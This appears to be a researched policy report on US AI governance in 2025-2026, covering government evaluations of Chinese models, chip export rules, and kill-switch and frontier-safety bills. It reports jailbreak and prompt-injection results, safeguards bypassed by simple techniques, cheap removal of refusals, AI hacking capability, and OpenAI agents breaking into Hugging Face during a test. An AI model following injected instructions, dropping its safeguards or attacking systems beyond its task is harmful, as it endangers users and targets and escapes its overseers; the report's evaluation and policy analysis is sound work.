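CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, as Trump's Action Plan had called for. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported larger differences in security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

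Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. CAISI found that it solved 40 per cent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. It agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers questioned it in Chinese, but 7 per cent when they used English.

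In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The table gives some of the scores behind that estimate, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
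| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The centre used a method from school testing to turn such scores into months. The method gives each model a single ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

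CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly ran the next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July, and tested only its hacking ability. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

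GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, then narrowed the gap. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They also accepted that defenders could use the model. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and designed the tests itself, so the figures on safeguards deserve some caution, but CAISI's separate assessment supports the finding about the model's hacking ability.

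CAISI published these later evaluations after it paused its public reports in June, so the pause evidently did not cover Chinese models. The government published Kimi K3's weaknesses but not the results of its tests of Fable 5.

### Objections to the tests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the centre's first results to do the same. "American AI dominates," he said, adding that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the centre had chosen its tests to produce the results he wanted.

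The later work mostly answers this suspicion. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old, but DeepSeek chose those benchmarks itself. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tasks that no developer could have trained on, though this also means outsiders cannot repeat the test.

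The single figure of eight months is easier to fault, because the statistical method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved less than half as many of the hacking challenges. The average across five subjects is therefore the wrong number for a decision about cyberattacks. On hacking alone, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

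The testers acknowledged narrower limitations in the Kimi K3 evaluation. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from one benchmark, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

GPT-5 and Opus 4 run only on servers that their makers or cloud partners control, whereas a business that downloads DeepSeek can add its own filters. The 94 per cent figure in the 2025 comparison of jailbreaks therefore exaggerates the danger to a careful business, though not the help available to an attacker, who would add no filters.

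None of CAISI's main findings concerned a hidden back door or a secret transfer of data to China. That matters in deciding whether ordinary American companies should stop using these models.

### The House chairmen's report

Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, think companies should be much more careful about using Chinese models. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that they opened an investigation in April 2026, after Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the results on 20 November.

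The chairmen made five findings. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to trace. They choose these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes at the same price. Much of the Chinese progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Beijing uses open release to make other countries dependent. The risks are growing because the models are becoming more capable and ordinary tests may miss flaws in their behaviour.

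Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives examples from the report's first 20 pages. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models in the United States for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash, the delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

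The firms' reasons for using Chinese models are commercial. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation. Airbnb replied to the scrutiny that the vast majority of its AI use relied on American models, and that it ran any Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to the Taiwanese news report *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (商傳媒, 2026).

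Garbarino and Moolenaar compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The comparison fits the way cheap technology spreads better than it fits the cost of removal. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. The chairmen's better argument is that a model can pass from product to product under new names, as happened with Composer 2, so a company may not know that it is using a Chinese model.

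Their evidence of harm varies in strength. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cite an estimate that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for $4,400. According to public reports, an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But attackers can still use DeepSeek's models if an American company stops using them for customer service.

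The NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September that six leading Chinese developers had used distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's knowledge. No court has tested this assessment. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that such remarks reflected American anxiety (*US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, 2026).

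Most of the twelve recommendations would not restrict private companies. The chairmen want a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations begin with support for American open models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the chairmen ask Trump to give American developers of these models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products.

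### What officials can do about a downloadable model

The framework exempts open-weight models from early-access testing for now, and a Chinese company without US government contracts has little to lose by not taking part. CAISI and its British partner did test Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to be released. They could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release.

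Export controls like those Lutnick used against Fable 5 do not help either, because they cover what leaves the United States. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The summary describes this as a way to block American access to their technology, but the list normally restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3.

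The department does have the power to restrict foreign technology entering the country, and used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Officials could try a similar ban on Chinese models, but it would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies. They have instead considered limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings.

In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three unnamed people said it was meant to discourage this use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the government.

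Disclosure would make the models easier to trace, which would address the chairmen's most convincing concern. But it would treat a support chatbot on an American server much like a coding tool with access to a company's whole codebase. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against both a ban and inaction, and limits based on use seem the most sensible middle course. The case for prohibiting a Chinese model is much stronger when it runs in a power station's control system than when it summarises customer complaints.

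### How the chip rules changed

The US government has much more control over chip sales than over downloads of open-weight models. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced processors, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones most developers want. The Biden administration began restricting sales of the best chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the restrictions.

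The Trump administration was stricter at first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July, days after Trump met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the company said officials had assured it that it would get the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China, though Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

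Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

In January 2026 the department wrote the change into its rules. It would now consider licence applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States, keep Chinese sales to no more than half the volume sold to American customers, and check that buyers would not put the chips to military use. Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they entered the country, which would apply to chips arriving from Taiwan for testing. He probably used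 an import tariff for legal reasons. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the 15 per cent agreement had been open to challenge on both grounds.

The payments are hard to justify as a security measure. If a chip would help the Chinese military, giving the Treasury a share of the sale doesn't reduce the danger, and if the sale is safe, the government has no security reason to charge for permission. The payments also give officials an interest in approving more sales.

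### The arguments over selling chips

In a CNBC interview in July 2025, Lutnick argued for selling China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes time and money. If Chinese laboratories build on Nvidia, Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to catch up, and Nvidia can spend what it earns on its next generation of chips. A total ban might instead create a protected market for Huawei.

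Some evidence supports this fear. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. But Beijing also wants its own chip industry, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20. To avoid dependence on American chips, it will probably limit purchases whenever Huawei can supply enough chips instead, so China would buy American chips mainly when it needs them most.

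Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. China has talented researchers and plenty of electricity, so computing power is the resource that the US government can most easily deny it. Chinese laboratories can use the H200s they buy to train or run the kind of model that the House chairmen want to keep out of American companies. A buyer's promise to use the chips only for civilian purposes offers limited protection, because the Chinese army can also use the open weights that a civilian laboratory releases.

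The evidence from 2026 favors the opponents of selling China chips as good as the H200. GLM-5.3 came within about half a year of the best closed models on hacking despite years of export controls. That could mean the controls failed, but it also means the remaining gap is small enough for more computing power to matter. The argument for sales is better for weak chips like the H20, which Huawei could more easily replace.

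### Huang and the president

Few executives have had as much access to Trump as Huang. He travelled with the president to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and the administration changed its H20 decision soon after the two met that July. He was also meeting with Trump in the summer of 2026, shortly before officials presented the testing framework.

Huang's access to Trump did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. In April 2025, after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20, but the government imposed the restriction within days. Blackwell chips stayed off limits even when Trump approved sales of the H200. Sacks and Lutnick also had their own reasons for favouring sales, so it is hard to tell how much Huang changed policy and how much he encouraged officials who already agreed with him.

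Nvidia's relationship with the US government became much more visible in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited input from the US government in saying that his return posed no national security risk.

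The suspicion about that person remains an allegation. The board's statement is not an independent finding either, since the company wanted its chief executive back and had good reason to accept reassurance. The government may have had solid intelligence behind its advice. But the advice looked like a favour, because the president publicly took credit for the return of the man who asks his administration for licences to sell Nvidia's chips to China.

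At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of company standards. He testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

Some smuggling is well established. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors were treating the H200 as a threat to national security.

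Nobody has shown that Nvidia took part in smuggling. Huang told the senators that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The lack of evidence does not show that Nvidia did everything it should have to detect smuggling, and lawmakers signalled that they would continue to investigate.

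### Two uses of the same fear

Trump argues that a slowdown would let China take the lead, but his administration has sold China hardware that could help it catch up. An official could defend both positions by saying that fast development at home and large sales abroad both help keep the whole world, including China, dependent on American technology. The chairmen accuse Beijing of pursuing the same strategy with its open models.

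This defence requires a lot of confidence in the American lead. Anyone who thinks a 30-day safety review would endanger that lead should find the chip sales much harder to defend.

The administration has been strict about China in some cases. It withheld Blackwell chips when it approved the H200, and suspicion of Chinese access reportedly contributed to the shutdown of Fable 5, which badly hurt Anthropic. But Anthropic had no way to sell its models while officials considered their concerns, whereas Nvidia got a licensing policy, a sales limit and a price.

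## Bills in Congress and the industry's political spending

Congress could have replaced the administration's improvised restrictions with a law. In 2026, members wrote several bills that would make AI companies open their models to outside testing or let the government stop a dangerous model. None had become law by early December, and two stalled in September because a single senator objected. AI companies and investors spent heavily on lobbying and elections, often on opposite sides.

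### Warner's safety board

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security faced an imminent threat.

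Warner's Secure AI Development Act, proposed in July, would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release and fined companies that did not comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill defined a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, much as Biden's order had (U.S. Senate, 2026). The September version gives the main role to a civilian department and doubles the time for testing.

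Opponents of compulsory review usually object that officials will use it to make unrelated demands. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) made this case in May against a review the White House was then considering. China began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. It added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and over time regulators came to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. Loesel wanted companies to keep sharing models voluntarily with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

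The history is a fair warning about any official who can block a company's revenue. But American officials gained that power in June without a licensing law. A statute could at least specify the allowed grounds for refusal and let a company go to court. Whether Warner's bill would do this well enough depends on how tightly it limits the board, which was one of the complaints against the bill.

### Two kill-switch bills

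Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue AI. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls his bill the AI Emergency Button Act. The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, as Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders. In a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argued that control systems would help the industry because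 customers trust machines that someone can stop.

Of the bills introduced in 2026, these two deal most directly with loss of control. But a switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it cannot stop an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The House bill also has a large gap because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an identical attack would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

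Without such an exclusion, companies might avoid difficult tests for fear that every alarming result would bring in the government. But an exclusion limited to tests that stay inside the developer's own systems would give them the same protection.

### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the bills on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

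The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone develop a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This threshold is much lower than human extinction, which makes it easier for officials to use.

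A company's duties grow with its size:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model it deploys. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan.
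- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The Commerce Department would license private bodies as verification organisations after finding that they are independent of the AI industry. These organisations would examine the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems and 30 days to publish the report with sensitive details removed. The White House accord that six companies signed in September also promises an outside evaluator, but specifies none of these terms.

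Each company would choose its own evaluator, so an evaluator might be lenient to keep a client. To deter this, the bill would let the department revoke the licence of any evaluator that approves inadequate safeguards. But it would also make evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the department would have to do most of the enforcement.

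The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time. It could then request a hearing, where the department would have to show its evidence. After that, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days at a time, which the company could challenge in a federal court in Washington.

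If this procedure had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the danger in Anthropic's Fable 5, say what would end the suspension, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on certain constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so court review would have come too late to shorten the suspension.

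The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop a restriction imposed for that reason by any other procedure. This would be the strongest check on the government in any of the bills, but officials might avoid it by citing a different reason. For example, they might restrict exports because of suspected Chinese access to Fable 5, even if nobody thought 50 deaths were imminent.

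The bill's definition of a frontier model is a more serious weakness. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in Biden's order, and lets the department raise that threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models that Obernolte and Trahan want to cover will fall outside their bill.

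Safety advocates might also object to the standard for acceptable risk, which is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is sensible for most products, but for AI it would allow a large risk of disaster if the developer could persuade an evaluator that the likely benefits were greater.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it.

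This power is much narrower than the one Lutnick would have under the Frontier Act, since a judge would have to agree before the model went offline. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in requiring a judge's approval first, but it also has good reason to distrust a power that officials can use before explaining why. Courts can act within hours when they have to, so delay is less of a problem than evidence. Officials facing a new kind of failure may not be able to prove that disaster is imminent until it is very close.

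| Bill | What triggers it | Who evaluates | Power to block | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | A planned release, or an incident | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards, but no reported power to ban a model | No reported override |
| Kennedy's bill | Rogue AI | No reported evaluator | Companies must have a kill switch | No reported override |
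| House AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | The department can order a shutdown or slowdown | No reported override |
| Frontier Act | The developer's size, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Private organisations with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model before a court rules | Overrides rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
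| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, for a block | Evaluators without a licence | Only if a court agrees | Overrides some laws |

Other members proposed simpler measures. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on a joint bill. On the day of the accord, Hawley called for mandatory national-security testing before release and said he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability.

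### One senator's objection

The Senate normally considers a bill in committee first, and opponents can then force supporters to get 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A senator can skip both steps by asking for unanimous consent, but the request fails if any senator objects. Senators mostly use it for uncontroversial business. They also use it for bills they expect to be blocked, because it makes an opponent object in public.

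Kennedy tried on 16 September, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul said the next day that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single floor session, and that Congress should first hear from the people who work in the industry and debate the rules. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw no appetite among Senate Republicans to do anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

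On 29 September, while AI executives were having lunch at the White House, Warner asked for consent to pass his bill, which he said had been "pared down as possible". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching enormous share sales would put safety ahead of their investors. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors.

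The procedural complaint was reasonable, since Warner's bill did not have a number yet and a mistake in a law covering the country's most valuable industry could be expensive. But senators had been discussing AI legislation since at least 2023, when Chuck Schumer brought technology executives to meet them, and Cruz chairs a committee that could hold the hearings he wanted. Cruz's point about judges was more specific, and Warner could probably have accepted some version of it.

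Cruz said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators' talks had stalled by the morning of Warner's attempt.

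The House did not pass AI safeguards either. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until it had, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" and praised the companies' own principles. Warner said he would keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

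### Preemption and the states

Cruz's demand for preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws on the same subject, has been part of almost every negotiation since 2025. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

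In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters failed to get such a standard into that year's defence bill, so Trump issued his December executive order. In it, he asked for a draft law, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some of those states' federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

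The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, which Warner said "lacks significant substance". In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits and disclosure from frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws (Mintz, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

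NetChoice, which lobbies for technology companies, supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the sponsors responded by narrowing the override. Under the Frontier Act, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. But this override has no end date,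 and judges would have to decide whether a state law from 2025 imposes a "new" obligation.

Companies want one national rule mainly because following many state rules is expensive. This is a good argument once a federal rule exists. The 2025 ban offered no federal rule in exchange, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it publicly. Anthropic's own 2026 draft would have overridden some state laws, and after criticism the company said the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

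States kept passing AI laws. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, days after Trump issued an order against such laws.

States have also sued OpenAI. California did so on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Republican-run Florida has sued too, so resistance to the industry does not come only from Democratic states. Congress may find such lawsuits harder to stop than AI-specific laws, because the Frontier Act would still let states enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. But a lawsuit usually starts after the damage, and establishing what the company should have done may take years.

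### Lobbying and election money

Companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, though much of that was not about AI. Nvidia, which was lobbying on chip exports, reported almost $5 million, up from about $640,000 the year before. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million, up from roughly $700,000 and $1.8 million respectively in 2024. These figures leave out most advertising and informal contact. They would not include David Sacks's call to Trump in May, which helped stop the first version of the executive order on frontier models.

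Election spending is much larger. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing strict AI rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its filings for the second half of that year show about $50 million in contributions, about half from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and half from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Meta committed about $65 million to its own groups, which focus on state elections.

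In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group.

So the presidents and chief executives who signed the accord in September were funding opposing campaigns. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when policy serves the interests of the regulated companies rather than the public. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, but the Frontier Act's heaviest duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The accusation applies at least as well to donors who want fewer rules, since they are also asking for a policy that benefits them.

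The early targets suggest that Leading the Future wanted to discourage legislators from regulating AI as well as elect allies. In November 2025 it named its first opponent, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, rather than his AI bill. Politicians in other states would have known that AI was the reason for the advertisement, but many voters may not have, which makes election results a poor measure of their views on AI.

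Companies and executives have also given to Trump's own causes. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to his 2025 inauguration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million of his own money. The White House's list of donors to Trump's new ballroom includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Google's share included $22 million from YouTube's settlement of a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspended account. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, in September 2025. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, had spent more than all of them, roughly $290 million, to support Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections.

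A company with business before an administration may give because its competitors have, so gifts like these do not prove that anyone bought a decision. But the president knows who gave, and Anthropic's absence from the list of ballroom donors can't have helped when officials were deciding how much to trust the company.

### Officials from the industry

Sacks is the clearest example of an official with a financial stake in the industry he oversaw. When Trump made him the White House adviser on AI and crypto, he became a special government employee, a status for people who work no more than 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, his venture capital firm.

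Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. The White House can waive this ban if it finds the interest too small to affect the official's judgement. It gave Sacks one waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that summer. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, and he had sold or begun selling many of his AI holdings. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, directly or through funds, and classed at least 449 of them as connected to AI.

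Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. The count probably exaggerates the conflict, since many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies and a stake in a fund may be tiny. The stronger criticism is that his job covered the whole industry. An official with shares in one company can stay out of decisions about it, but Sacks could hardly stay out of AI policy. His influence continued after he left the post, as his call to Trump in May showed.

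Other officials came from the same part of the industry. Sriram Krishnan, who promised that Trump would never create an agency to approve AI models, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, was a senior manager there. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Vice President JD Vance was a venture capitalist before entering politics.

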